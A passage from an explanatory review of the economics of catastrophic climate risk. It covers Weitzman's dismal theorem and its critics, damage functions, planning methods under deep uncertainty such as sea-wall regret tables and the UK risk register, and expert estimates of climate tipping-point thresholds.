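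Once there is such a bound, M is finite. The theorem says that M grows without limit as λ increases, however much data the analyst has. A simpler case shows the practical effect. If a catastrophe that ends civilisation has probability q, and η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to eliminate it is

share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

For a probability of 0.5%, this gives:

| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up |
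|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman uses the middle case, without discounting, as an illustration. He says λ can be estimated to within a factor of about ten at best. Changing λ by that factor, with everything else in the calculation held fixed, moves the answer from a third of consumption to five-sixths.

Weitzman (2011), *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls the infinity a side show. His main answer to critics who object to it is that analysts can remove it by limiting the loss, cutting off the distribution or choosing another welfare function, but their results then depend on a choice for which they have little evidence. He doesn't conclude that the world should spend nearly everything on climate policy, and he still considers cost-benefit analysis valuable. He wants economists to show how much their results change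 under different assumptions about extremes.

### Whether the conditions hold

Nordhaus accepts the mathematics but thinks the theorem holds only under very special conditions. Welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must fall slowly enough. Many fat-tailed distributions fail the second condition when people are only moderately averse to risk.

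Nordhaus also challenges the evidence for a fat tail in climate sensitivity. Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of 22 studies cited in AR4, giving about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance above 10°C. He then raised the figures to allow for greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, for example from permafrost, and rounded them to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objects that averaging the 95th percentiles of separate studies fails to combine their evidence. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the combined estimate should be about as precise as the second study's, but a simple average gives a range that is far too wide.

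*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) argues in reply that the 22 studies mostly used different models and methods, so treating them as repeated measurements of one quantity would make the result look too certain. Nordhaus and Weitzman both have a point, since the studies were neither independent nor identical. AR6's narrower range has since favoured Nordhaus on the numbers, because a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C is hard to reconcile with a very likely range that ends at 5°C. However, the IPCC has only medium confidence in that upper end, and Weitzman's larger figures included slow feedbacks that the standard definition of sensitivity leaves out.

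Nordhaus also proposes an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica show how temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over 400,000 years. A simple statistical fit to these records gives about 11°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. This should be an overestimate, because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so Nordhaus suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. With this limit, the tail of climate sensitivity cannot by itself make expected damage infinite.

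But a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. The economist Antony Millner, who reviewed the dispute, makes this point in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). The usual damage functions leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one high enough to boil blood. If consumption reaches zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes expected welfare infinitely bad under Weitzman's assumptions, whatever the shape of the tail.

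Millner also gives a physical reason why a fat tail in climate sensitivity may matter less than it seems. The time needed to reach the final warming grows with the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model, the warming by any given date has an upper limit even if the sensitivity has none. A sensitivity of 10°C therefore doesn't mean 10°C of warming by 2100 or even 2200. Most cost-benefit analyses discount later damages heavily, so much of the tail would have little effect on their results.

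Nordhaus also tested the theorem against data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, and by more than half in 1.1%. The whole set of disasters had a power-law exponent of about 4. Taking 3 as a round figure, he calculated that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

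This test is less reassuring than it looks. For declines of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, and the data at the far end of that tail all come from Liberia. On the usual definition of the exponent, the average that defines M diverges once η reaches the exponent, so Nordhaus's threshold for M should be 3, or about 2.4 for the worst declines. Weitzman's preferred value of 2 is still below both, but not by much. More importantly, a country in collapse can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, whereas a global catastrophe would leave no neighbours unaffected. Recent history contains no example of such a catastrophe.

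### A policy that cannot remove the risk

Another objection is that the theorem has no implications for policy. An infinite M means only that the first small transfer to the future is worth any sacrifice of present consumption, and several economists showed that the best total transfer can still be a moderate share of consumption. Millner replies that this assumes people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty. Climate policy can't guarantee such a transfer, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe remains possible even after large emission cuts.

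He extends the argument to policies that change the probabilities but do not remove the danger. Suppose the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ), where γ is the power in the damage function. Expected welfare is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

The power-law tail in the earlier example has g = 4. With η = 2, the right-hand side is 3 if damages rise with the square of the warming and 5 if they rise with the fourth power, so welfare is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. A policy helps in the second case only if it thins the tail enough for g to exceed 5. Millner suspects that the available evidence cannot rule out infinite values at every level of effort, and he concludes that the critics' objection on this ground does not defeat the theorem.

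### Asteroids and other remote catastrophes

The best-known objection is that the same reasoning would justify vast spending on almost any conceivable disaster. Nordhaus imagines that the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could destroy civilisation. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰. Since people can think of countless disasters with tiny probabilities, they would dominate every decision.

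Weitzman argues that only about half a dozen dangers are serious candidates for catastrophe, among them pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and that each deserves its own rough estimate. He worries much less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He estimates that a climate cataclysm within two centuries is roughly 10,000 times as likely as a collision with an asteroid of the size that hits once every hundred million years.

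His answer gives a sensible order of priority, but the unbounded formula still gives both dangers an infinite value. The bound fixes this. A once-in-a-hundred-million-years event has about a 2 in a million chance of happening within two centuries. With λ = 1,000, the formula for the worthwhile share gives 0.2% of consumption, which is large but not absurd. For a risk of 1 in 10²⁰, it gives less than a penny for the whole world. Tiny probabilities can dominate only if the assumed stakes grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, and a fixed λ prevents that.

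The drawback is that someone has to choose λ, and people who believe that the loss of all future generations is at stake may choose a very high one. The same reasoning also applies to the remedies, because, as Weitzman points out, nuclear power, buried carbon dioxide and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) may also have fat tails. Giving up 83% of a society's consumption to avoid one catastrophe could well cause another.

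### How much depends on the tail and how much on the welfare function

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that the fatness of the tail is decisive. According to Millner, Pindyck limited how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become when people are extremely poor, and found that a fat-tailed distribution can even be preferable to a thin-tailed one, depending on the limit.

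The earlier examples support the view that thin tails can justify just as much action as fat ones. The 83% figure came from a gamble with only two outcomes, which has no fat tail. A government that puts the chance of losing civilisation at 0.5% doesn't need the dismal theorem to conclude that it should act. The theorem matters more when the government has no such figure and has to decide which extreme outcomes to leave out of its calculation.

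Millner thinks the strongest criticism concerns the welfare function. Weitzman's function has the same relative risk aversion at every level of consumption, and economists use it mainly because it is convenient. Millner tests a smooth alternative in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does. This function gives finite results even if consumption might reach zero, but M still changes by a factor of about 10⁸ as one parameter, which nobody can measure, goes from 0.001 to 1. M becomes fairly stable only when the parameter is above 1.

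Millner adds that with any bounded welfare function, outcomes of sufficiently low probability can't change which of two policies is better. He concludes that the theorem has no bearing on policy choices. That seems too strong, because how low the probability must be depends on the bound. If the worst case is bad enough, a probability of 0.5% can still determine which policy is better.

The weight given to a catastrophe also depends on whose welfare counts. Millner shows that even if every individual has a bounded welfare function, their total may be unbounded if a few people are extremely averse to risk. A catastrophe that reduced consumption nearly to zero would kill most people, but Weitzman's model doesn't account for changes in population. Climate science can't determine whether welfare should be measured as a total or as an average over whoever is alive. A disaster that left a few comfortable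 survivors might hardly change the average, but the lost lives would count heavily in the total.

### Damage functions in practice

Economists estimate the cost of climate change with integrated assessment models, which link emissions, warming and the economy. Their results for severe warming depend largely on the damage function, which relates warming to economic damage. Weitzman examined the damage function in a 2008 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, in which damage rises roughly with the square of warming.

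| Warming | Loss of output in DICE |
|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% |
| 4°C | 4% |
| 6°C | 8% |
| 10°C | 19% |
| 12°C | 26% |

If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, output will be about 55 times as large as today. A loss of 19% reduces this to about 44 times, the same as if growth had been 1.9% a year. With this function, even 10°C of warming looks like a minor setback, and no plausible tail probability could make such warming dominate the analysis.

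By contrast, a heat-stress study by Sherwood and Huber, which Weitzman cites, estimated that at about 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat and humidity would kill people within about six hours of exposure. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never intended his function for such temperatures. The problem arises when a model runs thousands of random cases and applies the function to all of them, including those with extreme warming.

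Weitzman would prefer an exponential damage function that matches the quadratic one at low temperatures. This change alone makes little difference, since with the same parameter the loss at 10°C is 21% instead of 19%. The power matters more, and according to Millner, Weitzman later estimated it at about 6.7. Doubling the warming then multiplies the damage term by about 100, compared with 4 for a quadratic. Economists have hardly any data to choose between these powers because, as Nordhaus notes, few studies cover warming above 2.5°C.

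The results also depend on whether greater wealth can compensate people for a hotter climate. DICE assumes that it largely can, which is reasonable for the cost of air conditioning but less so for lost species or ruined health. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson modified DICE to allow less compensation. Weitzman reports that the recommended emission cuts were then significantly larger, even without any uncertainty about the climate.

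Random sampling can also cause a model to miss the tail. A run of 1,000 random cases has only about a 5% chance of including an outcome with a probability of 0.005%. Weitzman therefore recommends running many more of the worst cases, including those in which people lose 99% of their consumption, and weighting them by their probability.

### Tipping points and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. Governments use it to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth. For a long time, most estimates ignored tipping points or represented them with a single invented shock.

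Dietz and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined published models of eight tipping points, including permafrost thaw, melting ice sheets and a slowdown of the AMOC. Together these raised the social cost of carbon by about 25% in the main version of the model. That figure is a poor guide to the risk on its own, because there was also about a 10% chance that the tipping points would more than double the social cost of carbon. The largest effects came from permafrost and from methane stored in frozen deposits under the sea, which would add to the warming.

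Keen, Lenton and colleagues objected in 2022 that the damages were far too small to be credible. In the model, tipping points reduced consumption by only about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. Dietz and colleagues replied that their results, though probably a lower bound, were informative. They had said from the start that the literature left out some tipping points, many interactions and several kinds of harm.

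The critics again object largely to the damage function. In such a model, a tipping point does harm mainly by changing temperature or sea level, which the damage function converts into money. If that function is mild, even a drastic physical change will appear to do little economic damage. For example, a slowdown of the AMOC slightly reduced the social cost of carbon in the 2021 study because it would cool some countries that are otherwise warming. *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost of carbon* (Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo, 2025) added an effect that raises the cost, since a weaker circulation leaves more carbon dioxide in the air. Neither effect covers everything that a collapse might do to farming or rainfall, so the 25% is better read as the cost of the effects that economists have managed to model.

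### What an assessment can supply without a cost-benefit analysis

The IPCC's physical scientists don't put a price on damage and have no reason to choose λ or η, since those choices depend on what people value. But anyone weighing small probabilities against very large damages needs information that only scientists can provide, and a range ending at the 95th percentile isn't enough.

An estimate at a second point in the tail would help a great deal. The lognormal and the power law in the earlier example agree at 5°C but differ by a factor of 15 at 8°C. If assessors could put the chance of exceeding 8°C below 0.1%, they would rule out that power law. If they can't, they could say so and add that the chance of exceeding 10°C might be 0.005% or 0.6%, depending on the assumed shape. An economist would then know to try both shapes.

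Assessment authors can also report what would happen at temperatures for which no damage estimates exist. A finding that people couldn't survive the heat is useful even without a monetary estimate, because it shows that a 19% loss of output is an implausible estimate of the damage. Where nobody has studied the effects, the summary should say so, since analysts otherwise tend to extend a damage curve from 2°C or 3°C without disclosing that they have done so.

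An assessment that reports other people's cost estimates can apply Nordhaus's earthquake test to them by checking how each estimate changes when the modellers include rarer outcomes or allow larger losses. An estimate that levels off deserves more trust than one that keeps rising. A reader can't tell whether an estimate levels off from a single figure for the social cost of carbon.

The severity of an outcome is no reason to assign it a higher probability. Weitzman's argument supports the narrower claim that assessments shouldn't treat a small probability as zero merely because it is imprecise. With λ = 1,000, even a probability of 0.01% would justify giving up 9% of consumption, and 1% would justify giving up 91%.

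## Planning without an agreed probability

A government can't calculate expected damage if its experts disagree about the probability of the worst outcome, but it may still have to decide what to build. Planners have several methods that need no agreed probability, or only a rough one. These methods can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the costs and damage.

### Three heights of sea wall

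Suppose a town can build a low, medium or high sea wall for £100 million, £200 million or £600 million. By 2100 the sea might rise by 0.5 m, 1 m or 2 m. The low wall protects the town against a rise of up to 0.5 m, the medium wall up to 1 m and the high wall up to 2 m. The 2 m outcome is similar to the rise that AR6 said it could not rule out. The costs are invented. The table shows the town's total cost in millions of pounds, including any flood damage.

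| Wall | Sea rises 0.5 m | Sea rises 1 m | Sea rises 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 500 | 4,100 |
| Medium | 200 | 200 | 3,000 |
| High | 600 | 600 | 600 |

One group of experts gives the three outcomes probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%. Another group gives them 45%, 35% and 20%. Both groups think 0.5 m is the most probable outcome, so a town that planned for the best estimate would build the low wall.

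The town could also use "minimax regret", which needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what the chosen wall costs and what the best wall for that outcome would have cost. If the sea rises by 2 m, a town with the medium wall pays £3,000 million when it could have paid £600 million, so its regret is £2,400 million. The town works out the largest regret for each wall and picks the wall with the smallest one.

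| Wall | Expected cost, first group | Expected cost, rival group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 292 | 1,040 | 3,500 |
| Medium | **256** | 760 | 2,400 |
| High | 600 | **600** | **500** |

The town would choose the medium wall using the first group's probabilities, and the high wall using either the rival group's probabilities or minimax regret. Minimax regret doesn't always lead to the strongest defence. If the high wall cost £2,000 million, its largest regret would be £1,900 million, compared with £1,000 million for the medium wall, so the town would choose the medium wall.

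The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the town considers. At the original prices, minimax regret favours the medium wall if the town leaves out the 2 m rise, so whoever decides how far the sea could rise strongly influences the choice of wall.

The experts may not need to agree on an exact probability. On average, the medium wall costs £200 million plus £2,800 million times the probability of a 2 m rise, so the high wall is cheaper only if that probability is above one in seven, or about 14%. If the experts' estimates range from 2% to 10%, the medium wall is the better choice at any of those values. A panel would probably find it much easier to say whether the probability is above 14% than to agree on a number.

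### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making extends this idea to problems with too many uncertainties for a small table. Planners start with a proposed plan and use a computer model to test it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that performs acceptably under most of these combinations, even if another plan would do better under the most likely one.

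The usual alternative is "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on a forecast and planners then find the best response to it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains that critics think this encourages experts to understate their uncertainty. With robust decision making, people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The United States Bureau of Reclamation used it with seven states to find ways to make water supplies in the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris Agreement.

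The history describes these cases as successes, but some of the people who wrote it work at RAND, the American research institute where the method originated. A successful planning exercise also does not yet prove that the plan will work. Planners using the method must still decide which futures to test and what counts as acceptable performance.

### Building now and raising later

The town could also build a medium wall with stronger foundations for £250 million and raise it later for another £500 million if the sea rises quickly. The total cost would be £250 million if the sea rises by 0.5 m or 1 m and £750 million if it rises by 2 m. The largest regret falls to £150 million. The expected cost under the first group's probabilities is £260 million, only £4 million more than for the ordinary medium wall. Under the rival group's probabilities it is £350 million, far less than for the high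 wall. Both groups could reasonably support this option.

Planners call such a sequence of measures an adaptive pathway. For each measure, they work out the conditions in which it would stop being adequate and set a trigger point, a measured level at which they start on the next step. The trigger has to leave enough time for construction. If the town needs 15 years to raise its wall and the sea could rise by 2 cm a year, the sea will rise by up to 30 cm during the work. The existing wall is adequate for a rise of up to 1 m, so work must start when the rise reaches 70 cm. At 4 cm a year, it would have to start at 40 cm.

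If the town misses the trigger and the sea rises by 2 m, it pays £3,050 million. Pathways therefore work best for dangers that give some warning. A rapid ice-sheet collapse might speed up sea-level rise after the town has set its trigger, so the planners still need an estimate of the fastest plausible rate.

Regional flood managers in New Zealand and the national government of the Netherlands use adaptive pathways. London's version is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012. The agency planned for a sea-level rise of about 90 cm by 2100 but checked that it could adapt the plan to an extreme scenario of 2.7 m. It used the extreme scenario to identify which later options, such as a new barrier, it had to keep open, and did not build for 2.7 m straight away. The agency monitors the estuary and reviews the plan regularly. After the ten-year review, it moved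 the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

### The UK's reasonable worst-case scenarios

Governments also have to compare very different dangers, such as floods and cyber attacks. The United Kingdom compares them in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The 2026 edition covers 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios, and describes each as a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

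The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario with help from experts. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Using a worst case for every risk prevents an unfair comparison between the best case for one and the worst case for another.

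The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Each likelihood score covers a range about five times as high as the one below it, so experts can disagree considerably and still give the same score. Officials also score the harm from 1 to 5 across seven kinds of impact, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The 2023 edition of the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* added a confidence rating, shown as lines extending from each risk's position on a chart of likelihood and impact. Outside experts challenge the scenarios and scores.

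The 2026 scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen assumes that half the population falls ill, though the government acknowledges that the share could be higher or lower. The scenario has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

The method relies on a judgement about probability that readers can't see. Suppose a department considers a three-day power cut with a 3% chance and a three-week one with a 0.1% chance. If it dismisses the longer one as a "highly unlikely extreme", the register includes only the three-day cut, and hospitals buy fuel for three days. The government's guide doesn't give a number for "highly unlikely". Chances below 0.2% have their own score, so a low probability alone evidently doesn't disqualify a scenario. The department could show this judgement by publishing the worst scenario it rejected and explaining why.

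A single scenario can also focus planners on the wrong version of a danger. Before 2020, British pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus. The Cabinet Office allows several scenarios for one risk if they would need very different plans, as with coastal, river and surface-water floods.

### Stress tests

Bank supervisors such as the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve test whether banks could survive a severe crisis without needing to know how likely it is. The supervisor might specify a deep recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. Each bank's losses in that scenario are then compared with its capital, the money it has available to absorb them. If a bank with £12 billion of capital would lose £7 billion, it would have £5 billion left. If the required minimum is £6 billion, it has to find another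 £1 billion.

A test with a mild scenario may give false reassurance. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, published in 2023 by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body for people who estimate financial risks for insurers and pension funds, warns that the climate scenarios regulators provide are less extreme than the 1-in-200 events used in insurance rules. In a small sample of reports by large UK investors, one investor expected warming of 3°C or more to reduce its returns by 0.1% a year, compared with 0.2% for an orderly move to clean energy. All the investors in the sample acknowledged that their results for the hotter world probably understated the physical risks.

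A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works backwards. A bank asks which combinations of events would make it insolvent, and then whether any of them are plausible. This makes the bank less likely to overlook a danger just because it wasn't in the supervisor's scenario.

### The argument of "Planetary Solvency"

*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the institute and the University of Exeter, proposes applying this method to the whole planet. It argues that an assessment should start with the question "What do we want to avoid?" and then estimate how likely those outcomes are. The report argues that scientists tend to stay silent when evidence is scarce, whereas a risk manager should investigate a severe possibility precisely because so little is known about it. It proposes that an independent body publish a yearly risk assessment alongside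 the IPCC's summaries, and that governments have no veto over its content.

Climate policy has been compared with insurance. European insurers must hold enough capital to keep their chance of failing below 0.5% a year, while governments rely on carbon budgets with only about a 50% chance of meeting a temperature goal. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a 0.5% annual risk adds up to about 31% over 75 years, and missing a temperature goal is not equivalent to insolvency. Still, it shows that governments have never explicitly decided how large a chance of climate catastrophe they would accept.

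The report became best known for its loss figures. In its announcement, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2025) warned that the world economy "could face" a 50% loss of output between 2070 and 2090. A launch statement in Actuarial Post's *Current climate policies risk catastrophic impacts* was more definite, claiming that the method "shows" such a loss unless policy changes.

Spratt (2026), in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, traces the figure to *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*. The figure came from a damage curve whose shape depended on an assumed "ruin" point, the warming at which output would fall to zero. With other assumptions, the loss could have been 30% or 80%. On a simplified curve where the loss rises with the square of warming, the loss at 3°C is 56% if ruin comes at 4°C and 25% if it comes at 6°C. Spratt also finds the evidence for the ruin point weak. The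 actuaries reasoned that an economy can't function without insurance, but their only footnote cited an insurance executive whose remarks, according to Spratt, were about basement shops in New York and Mumbai.

Trust and colleagues can reasonably reply that the lower estimates also depend on doubtful assumptions. Published estimates of the loss from about 3°C of warming by 2100 range from 2% to 63% of output, and many models leave out tipping points, migration and conflict. Trust and colleagues recommend starting with the highest estimate and reducing it if evidence shows it is too high. This would guard against complacency, but it would also give the most influence to the most extreme published estimate, however weak the study behind it. A 50% loss is a useful stress scenario for a finance ministry, but it is not a finding about what 3°C of warming would do.

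The report's figures for deaths have even less support. A table in its appendix links 2°C of warming by 2050 with more than two billion deaths, and 3°C with more than four billion. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, presented these figures as the insurance industry's analysis and helped start a campaign called "4 Billion Dead". David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, explains in climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026) that the table is labelled "illustrative" and "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed to him that the figures were not based on any specific scientific analysis. Trust and colleagues had left deaths off their main chart because so little research existed.

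Neither critic rules out mass death. Spratt considers billions of deaths, perhaps over centuries, a reasonable worst case at 3°C, but sees almost no credible evidence for two billion deaths at 2°C. The actuaries did label their table, but many readers evidently missed or ignored the label and remembered only the number, as happened with AR4's sea-level range.

### Paying for the precautions

A government can't work out how much to spend from a worst case alone, even a well-supported one. If a hundred towns built the high wall instead of the medium one, they would spend an extra £40 billion that could have gone to hospitals or pandemic defences. Minimax regret can help each town choose a wall, but a government that applied it separately to all 95 risks in the register could easily run out of money.

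The UK government reduces the cost of preparation by planning for consequences that many risks share. A hospital generator is useful whether a storm or a cyber attack cuts the power, and an emergency response team can help after either. The government can justify paying for both without knowing which disaster will come first.

A sea wall protects only against the sea, so the case for building it depends much more on how likely the flood is. Suppose experts could agree only on one of the register's likelihood ranges for a 2 m rise by 2100. A chance of 1–5% would favour the medium wall, and a chance above 25% would favour the high wall. A range of 5–25% would not settle the choice, because the high wall becomes the better option at 14%. The town would then need a narrower estimate from its experts, or a wall that it could raise later.

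## Assessing tipping points outside the IPCC

A town that plans to raise its sea wall at a later date needs to know what could make the sea rise faster and how much warming would trigger it. AR6 named up to 15 candidate tipping points but was not explicit about the temperatures at which they might occur. Researchers outside the IPCC have published estimates of these temperatures since 2008.

### The list of 2008

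Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist now at the University of Exeter, and his colleagues published *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* in 2008. They defined a tipping point as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the state or development of a system, and called the parts of the climate that might have one "tipping elements". An element had to be at least roughly 1,000 km across, and human actions this century had to be able to push it past its threshold. It also had to matter to how the whole Earth system works, to the welfare of at least about 100 million people, or as a unique part of the living world.

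The list had nine elements: Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC, the El Niño cycle, the Indian summer monsoon, the West African monsoon with the vegetation of the Sahara and Sahel, the Amazon rainforest and the northern (boreal) forests. The literature review and an accompanying expert elicitation gave the first estimates of the temperatures at which these elements might tip.

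### What qualified in 2022

Fourteen years later, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) published the first full reassessment of the 2008 list and every later addition to it, *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. Lenton was one of the ten authors. The reassessment drew on more than 200 papers, according to Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022).

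To qualify, a system had to show change that sustains itself beyond some level of warming and has substantial, widespread effects. The first condition excludes most feedbacks. If every tonne of melted ice causes another half tonne to melt, one tonne leads to two in total and the process stops. If every tonne causes at least one more, the melting continues even after the warming ends. Arctic summer sea ice was on the 2008 list but did not meet this condition. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice, which speeds up the loss, but not enough to sustain it without further warming. The researchers still expect ice-free Septembers to be common beyond 2°C.

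The definition does not require the change to be fast or strictly irreversible. It also extends the time horizon from about 1,000 years to about 10,000, which suits ice sheets. Some other researchers require a tipping point to be abrupt, which would exclude ice-sheet collapse.

Sixteen entries passed. Nine are "global core" elements, which affect the Earth system as a whole, for instance by changing global temperature by more than 0.1°C. The other seven are "regional impact" elements, which matter because of the people who depend on them or because they are unique. Six of Lenton's original nine remained in some form. The other three, El Niño, the Indian monsoon and the summer sea ice, were dropped because the evidence for a threshold was too weak.

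### From evidence to a temperature

For each element, the authors collected evidence from past climates, present-day observations, theory and models. They then used what they call "subjective expert judgment" to choose minimum, central and maximum thresholds, and rated their confidence on the IPCC's scale. This is much less formal than structured elicitation, and they describe a new elicitation as overdue.

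| System | Minimum | Central | Maximum | Confidence in threshold | Time to complete the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8°C | 1.5°C | 3.0°C | High | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0°C | 1.5°C | 3.0°C | High | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | High | about 10 years |
| Barents Sea ice | 1.5°C | 1.6°C | 1.7°C | Low | about 25 years |
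| Amazon rainforest | 2.0°C | 3.5°C | 6.0°C | Low | 100 years (50–200) |
| AMOC | 1.4°C | 4.0°C | 8.0°C | Low | 50 years (15–300) |

For Greenland, the judgement draws on models and past climates. As the ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In one model, the point of no return is 1.6°C of global warming, with a range of 0.8°C to 3.2°C. In two others, it is about 1.5°C and 2.7°C. Past climates offer some support for the lower values, since the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation.

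A fourth model, which links the ice to the atmosphere, had no collapse threshold. Partly for that reason, AR6 found only limited evidence of irreversible loss below 3°C. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues point out that some of the ice loss in that model becomes permanent after about 2°C to 2.5°C of warming, which suggests a self-sustaining feedback. They put the threshold at 1.5°C, with high confidence.

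A central estimate of 1.5°C is defensible, but it is the lowest of the models' three central values, which average about 1.9°C. Another team could have chosen 2°C from the same studies. High confidence seems well founded for a threshold somewhere between 0.8°C and 3°C, but harder to justify for the central estimate.

The coral estimate has a simpler basis. When water gets too warm, corals expel the algae that live in their tissue and feed them. The corals turn white, and many die. The IPCC had projected that 70–90% of tropical and subtropical reefs would be lost at 1.5°C of warming and nearly all at 2°C. These temperatures became the central and maximum estimates of the tipping point.

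Bleaching is a local process, so one reef's death does not push a distant reef past its limit. Reefs still count as a single tipping element because warming is fairly even over large areas, so many reach their limits at nearly the same time, as on the Great Barrier Reef. If reefs turned out to have widely different limits, they would belong with the feedbacks that have no common threshold. Losses would then rise steadily with warming, which would be just as bad for the reefs but would give policymakers no particular temperature to avoid.

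A range in the table can be narrow even when the evidence is weak. The range for Barents Sea ice is only 0.2°C wide because it comes from two climate models, and confidence in it is low. The estimates have also changed considerably since 2008, when the range for both West Antarctica and the AMOC was 3.5°C to 5.5°C. The 2022 range for West Antarctica does not overlap with the earlier one, and the 2022 range for the AMOC is more than three times as wide.

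### What a central threshold means

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" once warming passes the minimum estimate of the threshold and "likely" once it passes the central estimate. By this rule, six tipping points become likely between 1.5°C and just under 2°C of warming, a result the paper's summary includes. The rule is easy to apply, but its "likely" is weaker than the IPCC's, which means a probability of at least 66%. If the central estimate is the median of the experts' uncertainty range, there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies below it.

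It could be lower still. The paper gives no probability distribution, but suppose the probability for Greenland's threshold rises linearly from zero at 0.8°C to a peak at 1.5°C, then falls linearly to zero at 3°C.

| Lasting warming | Chance that Greenland's threshold has been passed |
|---|---|
| 1.0°C | 3% |
| 1.5°C | 32% |
| 2.0°C | 70% |
| 2.5°C | 92% |

On this assumption, collapse becomes "likely" in the IPCC's sense only at about 1.9°C. The risks in the table are still serious, because a one-in-three chance of eventually losing an ice sheet that would raise the sea by 7 m is very large. But a minister who read that Greenland "tips at 1.5°C" would think collapse was certain at that temperature, when it was still quite uncertain.

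Collapse can also take a long time after a threshold is passed. Greenland's ice would add an average of 0.7 mm a year to sea level if it melted over 10,000 years, and 7 mm a year if it melted over 1,000. The ice melts faster the further warming exceeds the threshold. The authors think ice sheet collapse may still be avoidable if the temperature falls back below 1.5°C soon enough, probably within decades. Coral reefs react too quickly to be saved this way.

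A threshold estimate can therefore help a government decide which systems to monitor and how much risk another half degree of warming would add. It can't show when a collapse would happen or how fast, and the speed matters more than the threshold when planning a sea wall. The estimates also treat each system separately, although one collapse can make another more probable. The authors expect these interactions to lower the thresholds overall, but the strength and even the direction of some interactions are unknown.

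### The Global Tipping Points Reports

The same line of research grew into a series of large reports led by the University of Exeter. More than 120 scientists assessed the physical and biological evidence for the first, in 2023. That report concluded that at least five tipping points were likely to be triggered as warming headed past 1.5°C, according to Legal Planet's *How much should we worry about climate tipping points?* (2023), a post by a legal scholar who worked on its governance section. The second, University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), has 160 authors from 87 institutions in 23 countries.

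The new edition's main scientific chapter, by Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, rates dozens of systems with plus and minus signs.

| Rating | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| +++ | Several independent lines of evidence agree that self-sustaining change can occur, with strong precedents in past climates and consistent results across models |
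| ++ | Several independent lines of evidence, but doubts about timing, size or the strength of the feedback |
| + | A single line of evidence, such as one type of model or a simplified theory |
| ? | Conflicting or very limited evidence |
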